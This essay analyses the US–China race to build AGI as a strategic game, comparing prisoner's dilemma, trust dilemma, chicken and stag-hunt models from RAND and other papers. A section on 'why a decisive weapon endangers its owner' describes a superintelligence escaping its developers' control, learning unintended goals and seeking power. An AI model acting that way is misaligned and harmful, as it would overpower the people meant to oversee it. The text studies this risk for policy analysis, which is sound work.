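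Knowing that the first-mover advantage is very large wouldn't be enough to tell which game applies. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyses a bargaining game between two rivals. If the advantage is large and conflict does little damage, each side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other, as in a trust dilemma. Otherwise, each side becomes less aggressive, as in chicken. Applying this to AGI would require an estimate of how much damage a mutual race would do, which the Commission doesn't give.

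### Perhaps there is no dilemma

The advocates might also see nothing to regret in a race. They would then be describing what Oye calls deadlock, in which both countries prefer a mutual race (P) to mutual restraint (R). Roussel and colleagues note that the prisoner's dilemma is only one of the situations in which both countries race.

There is a good case for reading the calls this way. Aschenbrenner writes that the United States "must win". Mutual restraint would delay the medical and economic benefits of AGI and leave China free to try again later. The United States is also ahead, so its odds in a race would be better than even. Suppose Americans value winning at 5, losing at 0 and mutual restraint at 3. If they think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, a mutual race is worth 4 to them, and they would reject even a perfectly enforceable treaty. The same is true for any chance above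 60 per cent.

But this calculation assumes that racing itself does no damage, and Aschenbrenner insists that it does. He thinks the world faces "the greatest risks" if democracies and authoritarian states are locked in a tight race, because each will abandon caution for fear that the other will reach superintelligence first. A two-year lead would give the United States time to deal with safety problems, but a two-month lead would leave it no margin. If this danger takes more than 1 point off the value of the race in the example, mutual restraint becomes the better outcome again. Aschenbrenner also assumes that the two countries have something to gain by settling, since he proposes a deal partly to avoid a "feverish standoff".

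These passages count against deadlock, but less decisively than they seem to, because Aschenbrenner is comparing a close race with a comfortable American lead and never says how good mutual restraint would be. Nicholson left out the same outcome in his railway memorandum of 1903. Aschenbrenner's objections to treaties are stronger evidence against deadlock. He says that a treaty would be unstable, that the odds of a "good-enough" one are slim, and that governments have struggled with climate treaties, which he considers a much easier problem. He doesn't say that a treaty that held would be bad for the United States. Someone with deadlock preferences would have said so, because it would be the simplest reason to refuse.

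His position might change as the American lead grew. With a two-year lead, the United States would have high odds of winning and less danger of a reckless finish, so its leaders could prefer the race to any treaty. They would still race in the asymmetric game, and China would still yield. But the United States would be least interested in mutual restraint when China, facing defeat, had the most reason to propose it. The Commission's position is harder to infer, because its recommendation doesn't show whether it would have accepted an enforceable halt on both sides instead.

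## Which payoffs produce which game?

Neither Aschenbrenner nor the Commission put numbers on the four payoffs. In a 2025 report for the RAND Corporation, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon work out when the race would be a prisoner's dilemma and when it would be a trust dilemma, depending on how valuable winning is, how much speed helps and how dangerous haste is. Their basic model has only four numbers, and much of the dispute over a national AGI project is about how large they are.

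### How the RAND model works

Two equal countries each choose, once and at the same time, between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that shifts resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. Racing means choosing the accelerated programme. A country that holds back chooses the baseline programme, so it still develops AGI, but more carefully, and may still win.

The four numbers are:

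- A, the value of building AGI first, including the benefits of putting it to use.
- B, the value to the other country, which can adopt the technology afterwards.
- x, the chance that a country which holds back still wins when its rival races. It is less than one half.
- c, a cost that both countries bear if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and instability between great powers.

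If both countries make the same move, each has an even chance of winning. The four payoffs are averages of A and B, weighted by the odds, minus c if either country races.

| Payoff | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| T | The country races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| R | Both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B |
| P | Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |
| S | The country holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c |

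Suppose first that the United States is sure China will hold back. By racing, the United States raises its chance of winning from one half to 1 − x, an increase of 0.5 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so that increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). But racing also brings the cost c, which would not arise if both countries held back. The United States therefore does better by racing only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

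Now suppose the United States is sure that China will race. By racing too, the United States raises its chance of winning from x back to one half. This is the same increase as before, so it is worth the same amount. Racing adds no further loss, because China's decision has already imposed c on both countries. The United States therefore always does better by racing if China races.

The gain from speed, (0.5 − x)(A − B), separates two games. If c is below it, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above it, each country wants to do what the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and with these payoffs it is the trust dilemma. Deadlock can't occur, because R always exceeds P by c.

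### An example

Abraham and colleagues state their model algebraically, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Suppose first place is worth 100 and second place 20, and a country that holds back against a racing rival wins 30 per cent of the time. Racing raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points, to 50 per cent. The prizes differ by 80, so the gain from speed is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

If c is 10, racing alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 66. Mutual restraint is worth 60, a mutual race 50, and holding back alone 34. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 instead of 60.

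If c is 20, mutual restraint is still worth 60, but racing alone falls to 56, a mutual race to 40 and holding back alone to 24. Neither country now wants to race if it is sure the other will hold back. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability r, holding back is worth 60r + 24(1 − r) and racing is worth 56r + 40(1 − r), so holding back is better only if r is above 80 per cent.

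In general, the required confidence is the gain from speed divided by c, which here is 16/20, or 80 per cent. If c were 32, a country would need to be only 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back, and if c were 160, 10 per cent would be enough. Leaders who decide that the danger is slightly greater than the gain are therefore no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, but they would still race unless they were almost certain that the other side would hold back. Agreement that AGI is dangerous makes restraint possible, and the more dangerous they think it is, the less inspection and reassurance they need.

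### When two racers are more dangerous than one

In the RAND model, the second country to race adds no danger, so chicken never appears under ordinary assumptions. Chicken requires a country to prefer holding back when its rival races, and Abraham and colleagues consider the conditions for this unrealistic. In their formulas, c would have to be negative, which would mean that haste made the world safer.

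They do mention that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one, and that this would change the game, but they don't model it. The calculation below is an addition to their model and isn't theirs. Let d be a further cost that both countries bear only if both race. The mutual race is now worth 0.5A + 0.5B − c − d, and the other three payoffs stay the same. With A, B and x as before, there are four cases:

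| c | d | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 0 | 56 | 60 | 40 | 24 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 20 | 66 | 60 | 30 | 34 | Chicken |
| 20 | 20 | 56 | 60 | 20 | 24 | Harmony |

The dangers c and d have the same threshold, 16, because a country weighs each against the same gain from speed. If it is sure its rival will hold back, it considers c, the danger it would create by racing alone. If it is sure its rival will race, it considers d, the danger it would add by joining in. In the third case, c is too small to stop a country from racing alone, but d is large enough to stop it from joining a race, so each country hopes the other will yield. If neither can commit first, they may choose at random. With these payoffs, each would then race 60 per cent of the time, and both would race 36 per cent of the time. In the last case,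 both dangers exceed the gain, so holding back is best whatever the rival does.

Whether d is large is an open question, but Roussel and colleagues give one reason to think it is above zero. In their model, a winner that raced loses control 15 per cent of the time, and a winner that paused never does. If two countries are equally capable and fairly sure how AGI can be built, the model's formulas imply that a country that pauses while the other races still wins about 18 per cent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 12 per cent when one country races and 15 per cent when both do.

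A second racer adds only a little danger, so a country will hold back while its rival races only if the potential catastrophe is terrible. If the winner takes everything, then by the same formulas the trust dilemma begins when losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and Harmony begins only at about 8.9 times. The four situations that Roussel and colleagues identify do not include Chicken.

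Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar effect among companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Above a critical number, companies race even though each expects AGI's arrival to leave it worse off on average. This result is about companies rather than countries, but it supports the idea that the danger rises with the number of racers.

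The size of d also matters to the bleakest argument in this literature, made in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a response to the RAND model. The paper compares a country that deploys AGI first with one that follows. Both suffer equally if the leader's system goes wrong, so subtracting one payoff from the other cancels the harm from catastrophe. The prospect of a greater catastrophe therefore deters neither from deploying first. Nuclear weapons are different because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, and a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

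The RAND model has the same property when the rival is already racing, since P exceeds S by 16 whether c is 10 or 10,000. The disagreement is about where to start. Abraham and colleagues consider two countries that haven't yet chosen, so each may still hope the other will hold back. *Strategic Preemption* takes the rival's acceleration as given, so the danger can no longer affect the choice. But this conclusion requires d to be zero or small. If the United States could make a catastrophe much less likely by slowing down while China raced on, the danger wouldn't cancel out, and a large enough catastrophe would deter the United States from racing.

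### What the numbers stand for

The difference between A and B is the value of a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks it is enormous, while the doubts of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imply a larger B. If B were 60 instead of 20, the gain from speed would fall from 16 to 8, and with c at 10 the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma. The two countries could also raise B on purpose. A promise to share the benefits of AGI, like the one in Aschenbrenner's plan, reduces what each side stands to lose by coming second, but only if that side believes the winner will keep it.

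The value of x depends on how much speed improves a country's chance of winning. If China can quickly copy American models, x is closer to one half. At x = 0.4, the gain from speed is again only 8. At x = 0.1, where the faster country nearly always wins, the gain is 32, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma even if c is 20.

Quick copying may also raise B, since a follower three months behind soon gets much of what the leader has. In this model, the closeness of Chinese AI models tends to weaken the case for racing, although people who want a crash programme often cite it as a reason for urgency. But if a three-month lead is decisive, B stays low even for a close follower, and the case for racing again depends on what superintelligence could do in that time.

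In the RAND model, c is only the danger that haste adds, not the total danger of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is very likely to end in disaster, but equally likely at any speed, should set c at zero, which gives neither country in the model a reason to slow down. Someone who thinks careful developers would almost certainly succeed and hasty ones would occasionally fail might set c quite high.

A small added probability of catastrophe can be enough to change the game. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000 on the scale where first place is worth 100, then c reaches the threshold of 16 when racing raises the chance of catastrophe by 1.6 percentage points. People who agree that the risk is "small" can therefore still be describing different games.

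Governments may also give c less weight than they should. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma because states fear domination by a rival now and expect the danger from misaligned AI later. Its formula defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, with no term for catastrophe. States pursuing security in this sense cut safety work to the minimum. The formula explains well why leaders might race, but it can't show that racing serves their interests, because it omits the cost that could make restraint worthwhile.

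Finally, d stands for the added danger when a close race makes the competitors less cautious. Aschenbrenner's warnings about a tight race imply that d is large, but he expects the United States to keep racing even then, so he must think d is smaller than the gain from speed. An American president who agreed with him about the danger but thought second place was survivable could conclude that d is larger than that gain, and would then be playing chicken or harmony.

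### When the race lasts for years

Governments can change course every year, so a single choice describes AI development poorly. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a version with many rounds. In each round, both countries choose a speed, and AGI arrives with a fixed probability *a*. If it arrives, they receive the payoffs already described and the game ends. If it doesn't, they collect an interim return, such as income from less advanced AI, and play again. The interim returns T′, R′, P′ and S′ correspond to the four earlier payoffs.

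In the simpler variant, each country picks one speed and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

a(T − R) < (1 − a)(R′ − T′).

The left side is what a country gains by racing alone if AGI arrives in the current round, multiplied by the chance that it does. The right side is the interim returns it loses if AGI doesn't arrive, multiplied by the chance that it doesn't. In the prisoner's dilemma above, T − R is 6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as careful development earns about 0.7 points more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn over 6 points more.

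Careful development probably wouldn't usually earn more. A hasty country might have accidents that put customers off, but it would normally have better products. If T′ is greater than R′, this variant can't sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Threats can. In the second variant, both countries hold back until one of them races, and from then on both race permanently. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A country that cheats gets one round of racing alone and then an endless mutual race, or at least one that lasts until AGI. The condition that Abraham and colleagues derive can be rearranged as

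c + (R′ − P′)(1 − a)/a > a(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (1 − a)(T′ − P′).

The left side is the benefit of restraint. The countries avoid the cost c, and they keep the interim advantage of mutual restraint over a mutual race for an average of (1 − a)/a rounds before AGI arrives. The right side is the gain from cheating, which is better odds if AGI arrives immediately and one round of extra income if it doesn't.

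Suppose c is 10 and the gain from speed is 16, as in the same prisoner's dilemma, and the interim returns T′, R′, P′ and S′ are 5, 3, 2 and 0. If the chance of AGI is 10 per cent per round, the left side is 19 and the right side is 4.3, so the threat easily holds. At 80 per cent, the left side is about 10.3 and the right side is 13.4, so both countries race. The threat stops holding at about 59 per cent. If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, there are no later rounds in which to punish anyone, and the condition is the same as for a single choice: c must exceed 16.

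Repetition therefore helps most when AGI is far away. It also matters whether the countries know when the game will end. Abraham and colleagues assume a constant chance of arrival, and they note that in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, cooperation fails from the first round. The same reasoning applies if both countries know the year in which AGI will be close enough for each of them to race. In the year before, neither can deter the other by threatening to race, because both will race the next year anyway. They therefore race a year earlier, which removes the threat from the year before that, and so on back to the present.

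A confident forecast that AGI will arrive in a particular year could damage cooperation well before that year, because uncertainty about the date gives the two sides more to lose by cheating. But this potential loss deters cheating only if each country notices when the other has sped up. Abraham and colleagues therefore think verification matters even more in a repeated game than in a single choice.

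### Sabotage first, cooperation later

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, gives the United States and China a more aggressive move, sabotage. In his first game, cooperation produces the fastest economic growth for both, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a different kind of defection, because a country can sabotage its rival without becoming any faster itself.

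Root then makes the game more realistic in stages, adding first the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, then repeated play, then the possibility of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Conditions in which the two countries could cooperate to prevent proliferation appear only when he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems to others.

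The two RAND papers thus differ on repetition, which can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' paper but makes matters worse in Root's. The wonder weapons may explain the difference. A threat to retaliate next year restrains a rival only if the country making it expects to be able to carry it out, and a country that has fallen behind in such weapons might not be able to. In Abraham and colleagues' model, nothing that happens before AGI arrives changes either country's odds in later rounds.

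They agree more closely about what could restore restraint. Accumulating risks act roughly like a c that grows each year while the gain from speed stays the same. In the example above, c might begin at 10 and reach 20 after some years, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma without any change in what the two governments want. But the governments would have spent those years sabotaging each other, so neither would have much reason to be 80 per cent sure of the other's restraint.

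### Equal countries, shared beliefs and one winner

Abraham and colleagues list many ways in which their model is too simple. One of these bears directly on the American debate: the model treats the countries as equals, whereas the United States has better AI models and far more computing power than China. Dropping this assumption can produce results that cannot occur in a symmetric game.

Roussel and colleagues include a capability gap in their formulas. Suppose the winner takes everything, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same move. If losing control is less than about 1.4 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race. Between about 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses because it would still win 62 per cent of the time, and the follower races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Above 3.6 times, both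 pause. The two countries fear the catastrophe equally in this example and behave differently only because their odds differ.

The second assumption is that both countries have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. Suppose instead that Washington thinks c is 10 and Beijing thinks it is 20. Washington races whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back only if Washington did, so it races too. One government that considers the danger modest is enough to cause a mutual race, even if the other is badly frightened.

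A race can also happen if both governments are frightened of AGI but neither knows that the other is. If Washington believes c is 20 but thinks Beijing believes it is 10, Washington expects a race and joins it. Abraham and colleagues therefore say cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks, which means each side knows the other's view and knows that the other knows its own. A private American study of the dangers of AGI would not create common knowledge, however alarming it was.

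Countries can also disagree about who would be more careful. In *Strategic Preemption*, a country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to get there first, equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference in risk. The motive to race therefore grows with the severity of the catastrophe. American officials might put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent for an American system and 20 per cent for a Chinese one. If a disaster would reduce their payoff by 1,000, coming first is worth an extra 100 to them. If it would reduce their payoff by 10,000, coming first is worth an extra 1,000. Chinese officials could hold the opposite belief and reach the same decision to race.

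The third assumption is that exactly one country builds AGI. Two countries might build it a few months apart, which would probably reduce the difference between finishing first and second. It could also increase the danger. Roussel and colleagues point out that a losing country that keeps developing AGI may later lose control of its own system, however careful the winner was.

The RAND model also cannot represent a world in which nobody builds AGI. When both countries hold back, one of them still wins, only more carefully. Many supporters of a treaty want a halt, which changes the calculation considerably. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sets the value of a mutual pause at zero because nothing happens. A country that builds superintelligence alone either wins or loses control of it. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone has a negative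 value once the chance of losing control is above 10 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that figure and a stag hunt above it.

The essay responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who thought an agreement would make sense only if the probability were well over 50 per cent. By the essay's formula, that is true only if losing control would be less bad than winning would be good.

When the alternative to racing is a halt, with no AGI at all, the whole danger of building it counts against racing, including the part that careful development would not remove. Someone who thinks AGI is equally dangerous at any speed has no reason to slow down in the RAND model but may have a strong reason to accept a halt. In the RAND model, a country that holds back along with its rival still loses half the time, so a worse second place makes racing more attractive. Nobody comes second if both sides keep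 a halt, so the essay finds that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, although it does make each side need more assurance before it stops.

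## Does the danger of winning make the race a problem of trust?

*The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke and Futerman published a month after the Commission's recommendation, accepts the assumptions of those who advocate a race to superintelligence and argues that a country that held those assumptions should not want to race. Most critics of a race instead doubt one of the assumptions, such as that superintelligence is near or that it would be decisive.

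They grant that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and behave as defensive realism predicts. In that theory of international relations, states care most about surviving and want power mainly to protect themselves. Advocates of a national project also need a similar view of states, since they say America must race to avoid being dominated, not to dominate others.

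Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions. A rival might go to war to stop the project, the country might lose control of the AI it built, and even a controlled system might give a few people unchecked power at home. Rendall and colleagues also warn about loss of control, and they consider it the new danger in an AI race because earlier arms races already carried the risks of falling behind and of starting a war.

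### Why a decisive weapon endangers its owner

Losing control of an AI system means people can no longer meaningfully constrain it, even when it does things nobody intended. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until somebody fires it, a superintelligence would act by itself, and Katzke and Futerman think much of its military value would come from that. Its developers would have to specify the right goals, and even then the system might learn different ones. Even a harmless-looking goal could be dangerous, because a capable system can pursue almost any goal better if it has more power.

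They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but they argue that the advocates' own premise makes it both worse and more likely. It is worse because a system that could overwhelm the Chinese armed forces could presumably overwhelm the American ones too. If the United States lost control of it, the country would face an opponent stronger than any it has now. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay published by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven and written by the team behind Roussel and colleagues' model, contrasts this with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists understood how their weapon worked, and a working bomb endangered the people it fell on, whereas a superintelligence could endanger its developers even if they succeeded in building it.

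The argument is also that if superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, loss of control is more likely. To give that advantage, a superintelligence would have to beat today's armies, every other advanced AI, and any plausible coalition of them. Since rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress, Katzke and Futerman think this would probably require AI to improve extremely fast. Methods that controlled the old system might then fail on a far more capable one, and researchers would have very little time to invent new methods. A race adds to the danger because a government afraid of losing has a reason to move people and computing power from safety work to making AI more capable.

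An advocate can't easily avoid this problem by denying that the jump would be so fast. Slower progress would leave more time for safety work, but it would also give rivals time to keep up, so the first superintelligence would no longer decide the contest.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the probability of losing control is "high", but their reasoning shows only that it is higher than it would be if AI improved slowly. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still put the risk at 1 per cent, if they thought that slow progress carried a risk of 0.1 per cent and fast progress ten times that. Whether 1 per cent is enough to make a country prefer mutual restraint depends on what it would gain by winning and lose by coming second.

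### How much trust a country would need

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first. The race is then a trust dilemma, in which a country races only because it expects its rival to. They use holding back to mean building no superintelligence while continuing to develop other AI. They would leave other AI out of a treaty because inspecting all of it would reveal too many military secrets.

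They illustrate the game with this matrix:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell of a payoff matrix conventionally belongs to the player who chooses the row. On that reading, a country that cooperates while its rival defects gets 2, and the rival gets 0. Cooperating would then be best whatever the rival did, which would make this a harmony game. The matrix shows a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first. Katzke and Futerman write that a country does better to defect if its rival defects, so they clearly meant R to be 10, T 2, P 1 and S 0. The error in the table doesn't affect their argument.

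Suppose the United States thinks that China will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth pR + (1 − p)S, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Holding back is better if p is greater than

(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

P − S is what a country loses by holding back when its rival races. R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival would have held back. With these payoffs the threshold is 1/(8 + 1), or one in nine. A country could therefore hold back even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. The threshold in the RAND model is a special case of the same formula.

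The low threshold comes from assuming that racing is very dangerous. If the only possible outcomes are survival, worth 10, and disaster, worth 0, a payoff of 2 for racing alone means that a country with no competitor has an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers to illustrate a type of game, not as estimates, but they rely on the low threshold when they say that inspection could be "far from perfect" and still work.

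### A 10 per cent risk against a 20 per cent risk

Shortly before the matrix, Katzke and Futerman give an example with very different odds. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. It considers a Chinese victory just as bad as an uncontrolled system, because either would leave its survival in somebody else's control. Building therefore cuts the risk of the worst outcome from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, so a country that cares only about survival should build, and Katzke and Futerman agree that it would.

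In this example the United States is already 80 per cent sure that China will hold back, and it builds anyway. It would have to be more than 90 per cent sure before holding back became the safer choice. With survival again worth 10 and disaster 0, the two sets of American payoffs look like this:

| | The matrix | The 10 per cent example |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (R) | 10 | 10 |
| The US races alone (T) | 2 | 9 |
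| Both race (P) | 1 | 9 |
| The US holds back alone (S) | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence needed to hold back | 11% | 90% |

P is as high as T in the second column because the United States is so close to finishing that it would come first even if China raced. If the race were even, P would be 4.5 and the threshold would still be high, at about 82 per cent.

The United States prefers mutual restraint in both cases. The cases differ in how much worse second place is than a mutual race. In the matrix, a mutual race is nearly as disastrous as coming second, so a country that wrongly trusts its rival loses only 1 point by not racing, compared with 9 in the example. Advocates of a race fear second place far more than they fear their own system, so the example is much closer to their view than the matrix is.

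Katzke and Futerman say that their analysis holds even if countries only mildly prefer mutual restraint. Mutual restraint does remain an equilibrium in that case, but a fragile one. If racing alone were worth 9.9 in the example instead of 9, and a mutual race were still worth 9, the United States would have to be 99 per cent sure that China would hold back. Katzke and Futerman also say that this threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint (R) and a mutual race (P) widens. That is right if the payoffs for racing alone (T) and holding back alone (S) stay the same, but the threshold depends on those payoffs too. With R at 10 and P at 1, as in the matrix, but T at 9 and S at −9, the gap is the same and the threshold is 91 per cent.

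The example also values a world with a controlled American superintelligence at 10, the same as a world without one. This follows from defensive realism, but many advocates expect victory to bring more than survival, including new medicines and much faster growth. If American leaders valued a safe victory at 12, building would be worth 90 per cent of that, or 10.8, and they would build even if they were certain that China would not. They would do so at any value above about 11.1, which is only a ninth more than the value of a world without superintelligence. At the 80 per cent risk implied by the matrix, they would have to value a safe victory at more than five times a world without superintelligence.

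If racing is extremely dangerous, Katzke and Futerman are right about almost any government, even an ambitious one. If the risk is around 10 per cent, their conclusion depends on governments wanting little more than to survive. Aschenbrenner's claim that the temptation to break a treaty would be too great suggests he thinks both governments want more than that, so he could reject their conclusion without contradicting himself.

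### Others who see a stag hunt

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* does count the benefits of victory. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, its stag hunt begins above a 10 per cent risk. The essay assumes that the race is even and that losing to a rival is as bad as winning is good. The threshold formula can be applied to its payoffs to show how much trust each country would need:

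| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

At a risk just above 10 per cent, an agreement is possible in theory but requires almost complete trust. The essay cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk as having put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and takes this as a sign that cooperation with China should be possible by the industry's own estimates. At exactly 10 per cent, that is barely true. But the result depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be. If losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, which the essay also finds plausible, a 10 per cent risk would require only 9 per cent confidence in the rival.

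Hunter Ash argued that nuclear deterrence offers no model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas making an AGI and "firing" it are the same act. If one country secretly succeeds in building an AGI, the other has nothing to retaliate with. The essay replies that the decision to launch nuclear weapons is itself a stag hunt. In its example, peace is worth 0, striking first −2 because the victim hits back, a mutual strike −4, and being struck first −5. By the same formula, each side holds its fire if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one third.

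Ash still has a point about second place. A nuclear power is afraid to strike because of its rival's missiles, which the rival can display. A country tempted to build superintelligence would have to be afraid of its own system, and its rival can't demonstrate that danger in the same way. That country's restraint would depend on what it believed about an unsolved scientific problem.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) makes the more modest claim that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". She concedes that this is hard to get across when companies say they are racing and plainly are. Their behaviour shows that they think speed benefits them, but they could be wrong.

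Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also call the contest a stag hunt, but for reasons unrelated to losing control. They point out that one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another country from using it, and that anyone can download and run DeepSeek's models. For them, the stag is partly the gain from developing commercial AI together and partly avoiding mistakes, such as overestimating a threat and escalating.

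This fairly describes much of the trade in chips and software. It doesn't answer the case for a national AGI project, because the prize there is dominance, which two countries can't both have. Before calling the contest a stag hunt, Babic and Wong would also have to establish that each country would rather share a technology than lead alone, which doesn't follow from both being able to use it.

### Leaders may rank the outcomes differently

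All of these arguments treat a country as having one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The polling was by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the public will not make the decision, and the people who do may have more to gain. In a 2023 article in Time, Katja Grace wrote that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal about which company wins, while for most people it may not matter much.

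The same could be true of governments. A president whose country won would get the credit, and perhaps a great deal of power, while everyone would bear the risk. That president could prefer T to R even if most citizens preferred R. Katzke and Futerman count unchecked power as a danger of winning, but the few people who would hold that power might see it as a benefit. They would still not be safe from a system that nobody controlled, so a large enough risk of losing control should deter selfish leaders too, if they believe the risk is real.

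There is some evidence that American leaders don't yet believe in the danger of winning strongly enough to make the race a problem of trust. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which ignores the possibility that the winner loses control. Mueller, in an online comment, quotes a memo in which the US Department of War judges the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven also infers from investment and rhetoric that the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks, although it expects this to change as fear of uncontrolled AI grows.

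Heavy spending and talk of winning don't show that the leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma, because a government that wanted mutual restraint but didn't trust its rival would also do both.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* starts from premises similar to those of *The Manhattan Trap* but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It predicts that rational countries will deploy AGI even though they fully understand the danger, because they fear coming second even more.

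The argument uses two thresholds for the value of the prize. Above the lower one, a country is better off deploying first than letting its rival deploy first. Above the higher one, it is better off deploying than if nobody had deployed, even after counting the risk of catastrophe. Between the two is the "suicide region", where a country expects deploying to leave it worse off than if nobody had deployed, but better off than if its rival deployed first.

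A plain-language version from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives the example of a product that nobody would build in a normal market because it has a 50 per cent chance of exploding. Suppose AGI had the same chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 300. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other, and deploying AGI costs 10 whether or not it is safe. The expected value of deploying first is then 50 − 150 − 10, or −110. The expected value of letting the rival deploy first is −150, because the catastrophe is just as likely and there is no prize. Going first is therefore better by 40, though the country that does so still expects a large loss.

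With these odds and costs, any prize between 20 and 320 is in the suicide region. If the catastrophe cost each country 600, the upper limit would rise to 620 and the lower limit would stay at 20. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region because it makes deployment a worse idea but doesn't change how deployment compares with coming second.

The paper assumes that the rival is already racing, so its comparison leaves out mutual restraint. Suppose we add that outcome to complete the game, and give each country an even chance of being first in a mutual rush. The payoffs to each country are then 0 for mutual restraint (R), −110 for rushing alone (T), −130 for a mutual rush (P) and −150 for holding back alone (S), which is the ranking of a trust dilemma. Each country would hold back if it were more than about 15 per cent confident that the other would. If the catastrophe were worth −600, 7 per cent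 would be enough.

The same thing happens throughout the suicide region, because deploying there is by definition worse than if nobody deployed but better than coming second. The region is the bad equilibrium of a trust dilemma in which countries have already given up on reaching the good one. The two papers therefore disagree less about payoffs than about how much confidence countries can have in each other. Katzke and Futerman think a little confidence is possible, while *Strategic Preemption* assumes there is none.

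They also expect trust to develop differently over time. Katzke and Futerman think that trust would reinforce itself as each country watched the other keep to an agreement. *Strategic Preemption* agrees that reliable monitoring would help while AGI was distant, since the leading country could put safety first if it saw that its rival was years away. Near the end, however, monitoring could do harm, because a trailing country that saw the leader about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system of its own rather than accept defeat.

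## Can a secured lead end the race?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win by a large enough margin that it can stop racing. In *Situational Awareness* he puts a healthy lead at about two years. He expects that the United States could use part of that lead to slow down for safety, or move computing power to safety research. He also expects that once China saw it was going to lose, it would have to accept the American deal, which offers shared benefits and non-interference in return for limits on China's systems.

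The United States would have to gain this lead, keep it while rivals tried to steal or wreck it, and then turn it into a lasting settlement. The plan needs all three steps, so it is less likely to succeed than any single step. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the whole plan would work about one time in three.

### Gaining two years

By one measure, the current lead is about three months. Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure a lead of up to two years.

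Aschenbrenner would start by having American companies guard their algorithms and models far better and build their largest computing clusters in the United States, so that China can no longer take them. He warns that if China stole an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might finish first by taking fewer precautions.

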